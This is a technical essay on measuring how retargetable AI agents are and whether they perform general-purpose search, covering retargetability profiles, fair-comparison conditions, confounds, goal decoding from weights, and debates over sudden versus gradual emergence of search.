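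Richens and colleagues also note that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem's conditions. An experimenter could recover the odds that the door opens from this table, even though it does no searching and has no single entry for those odds. If the door became easier to open, someone would have to rewrite every entry that depended on those odds.

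The theorems in both *General agents contain world models* and *World Models in Pieces* also assume that the agent already accepts goals as an input, so they don't apply directly to the maze solver or the Sokoban player. They show that competence on many goals implies a model, but they don't show that an agent with a model can be given new goals, or whether an agent holds its goal in one place that an engineer could edit. To find out whether an agent uses the information, researchers have to change it inside the network and see whether the behaviour changes to match, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban player's planned routes.

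## Comparing agents on the three measures

An agent can be easy to redirect in one respect and hard in another. Redirecting the maze solver takes only a tiny edit, but it often misses distant squares. Redirecting Meta Motivo takes a vector of numbers, but it can be given a far wider variety of goals. The retargetability profile P(r, k), the weighted share of goals reached at competence level r within budget k, shows these differences.

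The profile is a convenient way to combine the three measures. It is not an established standard, but researchers plot similar curves for related purposes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends comparing learning algorithms with *performance profiles*, which show the share of runs, across all tasks, that score above each threshold. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends them because they show whether an algorithm is competent at most tasks or excels at only a few. At a fixed budget, P(r, k) is nearly the same curve, with goals in place of tasks.

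In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) put k statements typical of some trait, such as agreeableness, into a language model's instructions and then asked it yes-or-no questions about that trait. They plotted the results against k, using an index that measures how far the answers move from the model's usual ones. A model that already gives agreeable answers 90% of the time can therefore gain only about 0.1 in that direction, on a scale where a complete reversal scores 1. The retargetability profile instead records where the agent ends up, so a goal it already pursued counts in full. An experimenter who cares only about change should leave the native goal out of the family of goals.

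### A worked comparison

Suppose an experimenter tests three agents on the same 100 goals, each with a weight of 0.01.

| Agent | Budget per goal | Goals reached at half of specialist performance | Goals reached at nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 bits | 90 | 10 |
| B | 10,000 bits | 40 | 40 |
| C | 100 bits | 40 | 40 |

Agent A does a passable job on nearly all the goals, while Agent B does 40 well and the other 60 badly. One agent *dominates* another if its range is at least as high at every level and budget, and higher in at least one case. Neither agent dominates the other here, because A leads by 50 goals at the lower level and B leads by 30 at the higher one.

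A single-number index has to weight one level against the other. If the range at half performance gets a weight of u and the range at nine-tenths gets 1 − u, agent A scores 0.9u + 0.1(1 − u), or 0.1 + 0.8u, and agent B scores 0.4 whatever u is. With u = 0.5, A wins by 0.5 to 0.4. With u = 0.25, B wins by 0.4 to 0.3. They tie at u = 0.375, and nothing about the agents makes a weight above that value more correct than one below it.

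Using a standard statistic only hides the choice. The median retained competence is at least 0.5 for A and below 0.5 for B, so A ranks higher and B's excellent performance on 40 goals doesn't count. Agarwal and colleagues found the same problem with real algorithms. On a set of Atari games, IQN did better than Rainbow at thresholds of twice the human score and above, and worse at lower thresholds. Some rankings also depended on which average they used.

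Which agent is better depends on the job. Someone who wants a robot for miscellaneous errands might choose A, and someone who can't use half-finished work would choose B. An engineer who wants to give an agent one particular goal needs the list of goals as well as the profile, because a range of 0.4 doesn't show whether that goal is among the 40.

Agent C is easier to rank against B than against A. An agent's range can't shrink as the budget grows, because any intervention that fits a smaller budget also fits a larger one. C was tested at 100 bits and B at 10,000, so if the measured ranges are the true ones, C does at least as well as B at both performance levels for every budget from 100 to 10,000 bits. This doesn't show that C beats A, which reaches 90 goals at half performance with 10,000 bits. To compare C with A, the experimenter would have to test C at 10,000 bits and A at 100.

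The difference in intervention size also affects what the scores mean. With five possible moves per step, 10,000 bits could specify about 4,300 moves, but 100 bits only 43. B's interventions could therefore contain much of the plan, whereas C probably supplies most of it itself. However, if C needs far more training steps per goal than B, a profile that measures interventions in training steps instead of bits could favour B.

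### Conditions for a fair comparison

Both agents must be tested on the same goals, weighted the same way, in equally varied surroundings. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, point out that tests built from real conversations over-represent common requests. For example, many people ask for a text to be more formal and longer, but few ask for one to be more formal and shorter. Chang and colleagues therefore drew their goals evenly from a space of four text attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A model that had learned only the popular combinations would do worse on this test than on one built from real conversations.

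The experimenter also needs the same access to both agents. If one company lets outsiders edit its model's activations and another allows only prompts, a comparison of the two models partly measures company policy. It would be fairer to compare them using prompts alone and report the results of activation edits separately.

The effort spent looking for interventions should also be equal across agents. Chang and colleagues found that rewording their prompts hardly helped, but that generating many rewrites and keeping the best one reduced the error considerably. An agent given 128 attempts per goal will therefore look more retargetable than an equally good agent given one. Agarwal and colleagues describe a case in which this kind of difference reversed a ranking. The published results for CURL, an Atari-playing algorithm, came from a procedure similar to reporting the best score reached during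 training, while those for a competing algorithm, DER, came from the end of training. CURL appeared better, but DER did far better when both were scored in CURL's way. Reports on retargetability should include the number of attempts per goal, the computation used and the hours that people spent studying the network.

*Held-out goals* are goals the experimenter sets aside while developing the intervention method. Without them, an experimenter could find a separate edit for each goal by trial and error and never learn whether the agent has a general way of accepting goals. *HyperSteer* (2025), for example, trains a second network to turn a written description into an edit to a language model's activations, and reports separate scores for 500 descriptions used in training and 500 new ones. Of the methods it took from an earlier benchmark, only prompting could be tested on the new descriptions,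 presumably because the others have to learn each edit separately.

Finally, the results need error bars. If the 100 goals are a random sample, the gaps between A and B are too large to be sampling error, but a gap of five goals could easily be chance. Results also vary between training runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games and found that a reliable comparison of median scores would take 50 to 100 training runs per game, when most studies used three to ten. Testing a single maze solver is enough to learn about that network, but learning about the training method requires several separately trained ones.

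Agarwal and colleagues recommend estimating the uncertainty with the *stratified bootstrap*. For each task, the experimenter draws a new set of runs at random from that task's existing runs, with repeats allowed. The experimenter then recalculates the result from all the new sets. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval. In their tests, this worked well with ten runs per task but gave intervals that were too narrow with three.

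### What can be mistaken for retargetability

A more capable agent will usually score higher on new goals simply because it scores higher on everything. Suppose a large network reaches the windowsill in 80% of trials after an edit, and a large specialist reaches it in 90%. A small network reaches it in 55% after a similar edit, and a small specialist in 60%. If random driving never succeeds, the large network's retained competence relative to its own specialist is 0.89, and the small network's is 0.92. Relative to the large specialist, the small network scores only 0.61. Comparing each network with its own specialist measures how much skill survives redirection, while comparing both with the large specialist measures how well they reach the new goal. For retargetability, "the same baseline" should therefore mean specialists built by the same rule for each agent.

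Published results are mixed on whether capability helps in language models. Miehling and colleagues found that more sophisticated models tended to be easier to steer. Chang and colleagues tested models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that neither larger nor newer ones had a meaningfully smaller total error. The best of the main models had a median distance of 0.452 from the requested attributes, only about 41% lower than the 0.770 for picking attribute levels at random.

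Much of the disagreement probably comes from side effects. Chang and colleagues split each error into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it. Suppose a user asks for formality to rise by 0.4, and the model raises it by 0.3 but also makes the text longer by 0.3. The model undershoots by a quarter, and the side-effect score is 0.3 divided by the total distance moved (0.42), or about 0.71. A larger Llama model undershot or overshot less than a smaller one, but the side-effect score stayed high, at 0.718 even for the best model. Miehling and colleagues measured one trait at a time, so they could not have detected these side effects. A score for the vase robot should likewise count any lamps it knocks over on the way to the windowsill.

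Weakness can also look like resistance to a new goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes a control that helps tell them apart. It studies agents that stay skilful in new situations but pursue an unintended goal, as the maze solver does when it ignores the cheese. It checks that these agents do well where the intended and unintended goals call for the same behaviour, and score well on the unintended goal where the two conflict. An experimenter could test a redirected robot in rooms where the old and new destinations are side by side. If the robot fails there too, it has a problem with skill.

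In some environments, an agent reaches the goal whatever it does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a mouse in a grid with a black hole, where every path ends in the hole, so random moves are as good as the best plan. The specialist and the random agent then get the same score, so the formula for retained competence gives zero divided by zero. The experimenter should remove such goals from the family.

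Subtracting the random score doesn't catch every case. Suppose a driverless train stores the settings for five sets of points, which can route it to any of 32 stations. Changing these five bits redirects it perfectly, while random settings reach a given station only once in 32 trips on average. Its normalised score is 1 for every station, even though the train only follows the track. *Defining optimization* lists the bottle cap as a difficult case for a similar reason. Blocking a line would reveal the train's limitation, because it can't find another route.

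The experimenter's tools are the hardest factor to separate from the agent. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) distinguishes studies of how steerable a model is from benchmarks that compare steering methods, but any single experiment tests a model and a method together. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports a new way of editing activations. On the same two language models, it scored higher than prompting and earlier edits in a standard steering test. An experimenter with only the older tools would have given these models lower scores, even though their steerability had not changed.

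A network can also be readable but hard to change with the available edits. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a program could predict from an agent's activations how firmly it had settled on its next action, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But adding a pattern associated with a particular action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random pattern of the same size. According to the paper, this doesn't show that the activations are irrelevant, since the study tried only certain layers and directions and had no edit known to work on that model for comparison.

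The best safeguard is to try every method on every agent and report all the results. If one method works best on agent A and another on agent B, each agent's profile should use the method that works best on it, provided the search effort was equal for both agents. Even so, a network researchers have studied for years will have an advantage over a newly released one.

### Can anyone read a goal off a network?

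Rajcic and Søgaard raise a more basic objection, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Part of their argument is *multiple realisability*, the idea that different systems can pursue the same goal by entirely different internal means, and that even one system may contain several such means. A detector trained on one network's internals may therefore be useless on another's.

To support this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups that a straight line could separate, but the groups' positions and spreads differed between tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. Once they had enough networks for a meaningful test, neither kind of classifier did better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals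 directly.

The order of the neurons may also explain the failure. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) explains that rearranging the neurons in a hidden layer changes the list of weights but not what the network does. Ten hidden neurons can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so networks that behave identically can look unrelated to a classifier that reads raw weights. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the limits of their classifier might explain the result, but they doubt it because both kinds of classifier failed.

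Later work shows that weights can reveal what a network was trained to do, at least among related networks. In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) predicted which classes of images a network had been trained on from the weights of a single layer. They were right 79% to 97% of the time, depending on the type of network, compared with 51% to 66% for a method based on simple statistics of the weights. All the networks of a given type had started from the same pretrained weights, and they subtracted a shared reference to leave mostly the differences between networks. An earlier method that used the weights without subtracting anything scored 78% to 92%, so the common origin seems to matter more than the subtraction. The study tested only image classifiers, and its result does not extend to networks with unrelated origins.

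The larger problem with using the 1,000-network experiment to assess retargetability is that it involved no interventions. If 1,000 vase robots each stored their destination in a different memory slot and in their own code, a classifier that read their memories could easily fail to learn where any robot was going. Each owner could still redirect their robot by overwriting two numbers, once they had found the slot and worked out the code. Multiple realisability means the experimenter has to repeat that search for every robot, but it does not reduce the number of places each robot can be sent.

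An agent also doesn't need an explicit representation of its goal to be retargetable. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice whose brain cells track progress through a task, and suggest that an agent may not represent the goal itself. The Heist network may work this way, since its activations rise as it collects items, but experimenters still redirected it.

The objection is stronger against claims about what an edit has changed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check possible explanations exhaustively, and they found many sub-networks that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Two different algorithms also matched the network perfectly under interventions on its internal states. *When Does Activation Steering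 Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) likewise notes that interventions with the same effect on behaviour need not point to a single internal representation. So an experimenter whose edit sends the mouse to a new square has shown that the edit redirects the mouse, but has not found "the goal". Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could settle for explanations that let them predict or manipulate a network, and a retargetability profile needs only the manipulation.

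Rajcic and Søgaard's point about *granularity* applies to the profile. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or anything yellow. Similarly, a robot that takes a vase to the windowsill in every test might be heading for the windowsill or for the brightest spot in the room. Its score on the stated goal is the same either way, but after dark the two goals would lead it to different places. Experimenters can include tests that separate the likely alternatives, but they can never rule out every alternative.

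Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that any such measurement describes how well a system fits the framework used to observe it, not a property of the system alone. This is true of a retargetability profile, which depends on the goal family, the interventions and the baseline. Researchers can still compare agents when all three are the same, just as drivers can compare the fuel economy of two cars tested on the same route. MacDermott and colleagues' *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), one of the main targets of the criticism, also defines its measure relative to a stated goal or class of goals. The measure scores how well the assumption that an agent is pursuing that goal predicts the agent's behaviour.

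Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal, though Arghal and colleagues come closest. They cite Rajcic and Søgaard and agree that behaviour alone is not enough to establish an agent's goals, partly because an agent may fail through lack of ability. They therefore compare the agent's moves with the map they decoded from its activations, but their single-layer edits failed, so it remains unclear whether the agent uses the decoded information. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness may be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

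## Thresholds that could mark general-purpose search

A retargetability profile doesn't show whether an agent finds its plans by general-purpose search, and researchers have not agreed on a threshold for deciding this. Wentworth's definition requires only a "fairly broad range" of goals, so readers could disagree about whether a route finder that accepts any town in one country meets it.

Some readers also think the definition is too broad. In a comment on *What’s General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, Oliver Sourbut pointed out that it seems to include matrix inversion, a calculation that can be used to fit a line to data. Matrix inversion solves a wide range of problems but never compares options. Sourbut reserves "search" for processes that produce proposals and evaluate them.

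Without an agreed threshold, an experimenter can ask which rival explanations a result would rule out. Five criteria seem worth considering: success on unseen goals, success in unseen environments, low resource use per goal, improvement with more computation, and use of the same process on subgoals.

### Goals absent from training

An agent that succeeds on goals it never trained on can't be relying only on a separate stored response for each training goal. But it may succeed because the new goal resembles an old one. For example, a robot trained to put vases at every second spot along a shelf could probably reach the spots in between by blending two movements it has learned.

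*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. The paper compares chess with "chmess", a version with altered rules. Chmess may be no harder than chess, but it is much rarer, and the theory predicts that rarity matters more for language models than for people.

The theory fits almost any result unless someone defines "sufficiently similar" before the test, because its defenders can explain a success by saying that the training data must have contained something close enough. An experimenter should therefore choose new goals at several stated distances from the training goals and report how quickly the score falls as the distance grows.

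### How much a table would have to store

A simple count can sometimes rule out the possibility that an agent relies on stored answers. Suppose a fixed world has 100 states, the agent has four possible moves, and each goal is to reach one of the 100 states. A complete table lists the best move for every combination of current state and goal. Recording one of four moves takes 2 bits, so the table needs 100 × 100 × 2, or 20,000 bits.

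In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random sequences, which a model can only memorise, and found that they stored about 3.8 bits per 32-bit weight. At that rate, a network with 3.5 million weights, like the maze solver, could store about 13 million bits, enough for more than 600 copies of the table. Even a perfect score on all 100 goals therefore doesn't rule out memorisation.

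Suppose each goal is an ordered list of five states, with repeats allowed. There are 100^5, or ten billion, such lists, and a table for all of them would need about 2 trillion bits. The weights contain about 18,000 times fewer bits, so the network can't contain the table. If the agent succeeds on a random sample of lists, it must be choosing its moves in some other way.

But the agent still doesn't need to search. It can use the 20,000-bit table to reach the first state on the list, cross that state off, and look up the route to the next. The resulting route is the shortest possible, because the shortest route through places in a fixed order is the shortest routes between them joined end to end. So even a vast number of goals doesn't require search if the agent can pursue the parts of each goal one at a time.

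The parts have to interact. For example, the task could be to visit five states in any order, in as few moves as possible. There are about 75 million sets of five states, so a table would need about 15 billion bits, which is still over 130 times what the weights contain. The single-goal table no longer solves the problem, because the best first move depends on the whole set.

A corridor with three targets shows why. One target is three squares to the agent's left, and the others are two and six squares to its right. An agent that always heads for the nearest remaining target takes 2 + 4 + 9 = 15 moves. Going left first takes 3 + 9 = 12.

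An agent could solve such problems by storing the distance between every pair of states and comparing the 120 possible orders of five targets. Comparing the orders is a form of search, but the stored distances tie it to one world. The test therefore needs layouts the agent hasn't seen and a goal family too large to store, whose goals the agent can't split into independent parts. It should also include many cases like the corridor, because heading for the nearest target often works nearly as well as the best plan.

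The storage argument can show that a network is too small to contain a table, but not that a larger network has learned one. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. With a clock of 113 numbers, memorising the training answers would take about 43,000 bits. Some networks that could have stored all their training answers learned the general rule without memorising them first.

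Song and Ye explain this as a race between learning the rule and memorising the answers. They measured how long a network took to get unseen divisions right, and how long a network of the same size took to memorise an equal amount of random data. Learning the rule was faster in the smaller networks, while memorising was faster in the larger ones, which tended to learn the training answers well before the rule.

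### New goals in new surroundings

If a test changes the surroundings along with the goal, an agent cannot pass by relying on a stored map and the routes on it. Behavioural foundation models usually fail this test because they can adapt to new rewards in a familiar layout but not to several layouts at once.

Small transformers can pass this threshold. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), each problem gave the network a new graph (a set of points joined by one-way links), a start and a goal. The network had to name the next point on a path to the goal. The researchers trained a six-layer network on 883 million problems. When they generated the training graphs in a simple random way, the network usually had to look only one or two steps ahead, and it did badly on problems that required more. When they made short and long look-aheads equally common and removed shortcuts from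 the data, it was nearly perfect on unseen graphs.

They then reconstructed how the network solved individual problems. For every point in parallel, the network stored the set of other points reachable from it. Each layer merged these sets, so the number of points the network could search over grew exponentially with the number of layers.

This is search by most definitions, but a network trained on look-aheads of up to 12 steps could manage at most 14. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and neither adding weights nor letting the network write out intermediate steps solved this. These were tiny networks trained from scratch, so the results may not apply to today's large models.

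All the problems also had the same kind of goal, reaching a point. Success in new surroundings shows that the agent isn't relying on a stored map, but its planner might still handle only one kind of goal. The new goals should therefore include new kinds of tasks, not just new destinations.

### A cost close to that of naming the goal

If redirecting an agent takes barely more bits than naming the goal, the intervention can't be supplying the plan. In the 100-state world, naming a single state takes 6.6 bits and naming an ordered list of five takes 33, but writing out a move for every state takes 200.

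Nobody has established how close to the minimum length a goal's specification must be for an agent to count as using general-purpose search. An agent may need its goals in a wordy format, which adds a fixed number of bits that don't help it. Measuring how the specification's length grows may be more informative. Doubling the number of possible goals should add about one bit to each specification. Making the routes longer while keeping the number of goals the same should add none.

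A low cost still doesn't exclude stored answers, as the robot with nine stored tables of moves showed.

### More computation

If an agent scores higher on new goals when it gets more computation, it is not just looking up its moves, because a lookup table gives the same answer regardless of how much computation is available.

The Sokoban player does better on its native goal when it has extra time. Bush and colleagues found that this ability emerged during training together with the plans in the network's activations, which makes it more likely that the network uses the extra time to improve its plans.

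Extra computation can also help an agent that doesn't search. Suppose a language model answers a question from memory 20 times and then picks its most common answer. If it is right more often than not, this will usually cancel out its random mistakes. To check for this, an experimenter can include goals that are only one move away. Extra search should help little on these goals, but repeated answering should still help.

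A lack of improvement doesn't rule out search either, because the agent may already have found the best plan. The test needs goals on which the agent can still improve.

### Reuse on subgoals

Wentworth's argument for retargetable search relies on a process that can call itself on subgoals. If an agent uses the same process to find a route to Sacramento whether Sacramento is the final destination or a stop on the way to Seattle, that would rule out a separate planner for each destination.

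The agent's behaviour alone can't establish this. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies that act the same way whether they receive a distant goal or a waypoint on the route to it. Such a policy needs no planner when it acts. It learns d(s, g), a measure of how hard it is to get from state s to goal g, and picks the action that leaves the smallest remaining distance. The design of the network forces these distances to obey the triangle inequality: for any waypoint w,

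d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

A detour is therefore never shorter than the direct route. If w lies on a shortest route to g, the two sides are equal, and a best move toward w is also a best move toward g.

Myers and colleagues proved that, in a world without randomness, if such a policy is optimal for all nearby goals from any starting point, it is also optimal for all distant goals. Each step of the proof doubles the distance covered. The policy could therefore train only on short trips, succeed on long ones, and treat each intermediate stop as it would a final destination, without looking ahead.

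To test whether an agent reuses a process, the experimenter has to intervene inside the agent. For example, they could find the part of a network that computes routes to Sacramento and disable it. If trips to Seattle through Sacramento then fail as trips to Sacramento do, while trips that avoid Sacramento still work, the agent probably uses that part for subgoals too. To show that the process is general, the experimenter would also have to show that the same part handles other cities.

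### Two agents that pass different tests

The table applies the five criteria to a goal-vector policy, which does no search when it acts, and to the Sokoban player, a strong planner tuned to one goal.

| Criterion | Goal-vector policy | Sokoban player |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen goals | Often succeeds if the goal fits its format | Little evidence beyond its native goal |
| Unseen surroundings as well | Usually fails on new layouts | Solves new levels, but with the same kind of goal |
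| Cost close to naming the goal | About 4,000 bits for a typical vector, whatever the goal | Unknown |
| More computation helps | No, because each action takes a fixed amount of computation | Yes, on its native goal |
| Reuse on subgoals | Can behave as if it reuses a process | Uses the same kernels to extend many routes, all of them for moving boxes to targets |

An experimenter could mistake the goal-vector policy for a general planner by testing only unseen goals, or the Sokoban player for one by testing only the effect of extra computation. The theorems about world models can't show whether an agent is a general planner, because they concern what its choices reveal about its environment, not how it plans.

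Evidence of general-purpose search would be more convincing if one agent met several criteria in the same trials. The experimenter could give it unseen goals with interacting parts, in unseen layouts, using short instructions, and then vary its thinking time. If the agent did well, and extra time helped it on goals that needed longer plans, stored answers would be a very poor explanation. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of goals in the test.

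### Wentworth's case for a sudden change

*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* raises the possibility that an AI system's capabilities will increase rapidly once it learns general-purpose search, especially if it has already learned many general heuristics. A system might know how to estimate distances and spot scarce resources, but use each skill only in the tasks where it learned it. A process that could apply these skills to any goal would make them all more useful at once. This possibility is consistent with a sharp threshold during training, although under Wentworth's definition the range of goals is a matter of degree.

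In the comments, Thane Ruthenis added a reason to expect general search. Agents often face situations they could not have memorised, and if failure is fatal, there is direct pressure towards generality. Wentworth agreed that the essay had missed this point.

Ivan Vendrov found the argument about general ways of producing heuristics convincing, but rejected the claim that training favours compact policies, arguing that it usually favours small weights rather than short programs. Vendrov reasoned that if most of a network's weights were free to vary, engineers should be able to shrink GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, by a factor of 10 to 100. Vendrov said they could shrink it only by a factor of about two before its performance dropped sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that having half of a network's directions free to vary is already a lot, and that favouring small weights may be nearly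 the same as favouring simple programs.

Vendrov also thought the argument from subgoals applied only to recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves, and not to transformers. This objection is weaker for language models that write out their reasoning, because their earlier steps become input for the next one.

### Evidence from small networks

*Grokking* is when a network memorises its training answers and only much later gets new ones right. In Song and Ye's experiment on modular division, only the larger networks showed this delay consistently. On clocks of 197 and 199 numbers, no network size they tried showed it in all ten training runs. Modular division is much simpler than planning, but the experiment shows that a network can learn a general rule without a late jump.

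Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, found both a sharp threshold and a continuum in networks that search. They studied depth-first search, which follows one path to a dead end, then backs up and tries another branch. They measured a layer's size as the product of its number of attention heads, its width and its numerical precision. For graphs with N points and many links, they proved that a one-layer transformer's size must grow at least as fast as N². With two layers, growth in proportion to N log N is enough.

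Beyond two layers, the improvement comes by degrees. For any k of at least 3, Ma and Sojoudi constructed a k-layer transformer that can check before each move whether the goal is within

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. That is two steps for three layers, five for five layers, and 129 for ten. Each further layer roughly doubles how far the transformer can look ahead, and no particular distance marks the point where the search becomes general.

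They also trained a two-layer network, with the first layer fixed in advance, and tested it on 64,325 situations from 300 random graphs. By about time 40 on their training scale, it chose correctly in all but one kind of situation. It didn't master the remaining kind, in which a point linked back to the one the search had just left, until about time 20,000. The network's ability to search would have seemed to appear early or very late, depending on which situations an experimenter tested.

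### Shah's case for a minor role

Rohin Shah expected search to play a "more cursory role" in real systems. In the discussion of *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Shah argued that a model can't compare 10^100 plans when it can perform only 10^15 operations. It might compare ten plans, or even a million, but most of the work would be coming up with good candidates.

If the quality of candidate plans follows a bell curve, the best of ten is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million is about 4.9. Comparing 100,000 times as many plans therefore adds about 3.4 standard deviations. Heuristics that raised the average candidate by that amount would give the same result with only ten plans.

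Shah's view fits a continuum, since an agent can rely on search and heuristics in any proportion. *Searching for Searching for Search* describes how such a continuum could arise in training, as heuristics accumulate and together approximate search more and more closely. An experimenter could try to locate an agent on this continuum by varying how many candidate plans it compares while keeping the source of those plans fixed.

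One reply to the Stockfish argument was that the riskiest AI systems will have to generalise well, so they will be closer to fully general than to fully specialised.

### Tables of shallow circuits

*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, posted in March 2026, proposes that a language model contains a huge number of small circuits, each only a limited number of steps deep, and that it selects the ones that suit the problem and chains them together. The author's impression is that models often try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failure to work out a new one.

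On this view, a model that reasons in writing must compress the result of each round of computation into a *token*, a word or piece of a word that carries only about ten bits. Commenters replied that a model can also consult internal states from earlier tokens, which hold far more information. Another commenter pointed out that shallow circuits can combine into almost any program, as simple logic gates do in a computer, and another thought that humans mostly use shallow heuristics too. The post concedes that long written reasoning allows much more step-by-step computation, and that its effect on the theory is still unclear.

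The theory is consistent with a continuum, because a model can gain circuits and build longer chains a little at a time. But gradual progress can still look sudden in a test. If each step of a plan works 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the plan, a 100-step plan succeeds 37% of the time. Raising the reliability of each step to 99.9% increases this to 90%. If the test requires a 90% success rate, the agent would go from failing to passing, although each step improved by less than one percentage point. To distinguish this from the sudden arrival of a new process, experimenters could test an agent throughout training on plans of several lengths and record the success rates of both single steps and whole plans.
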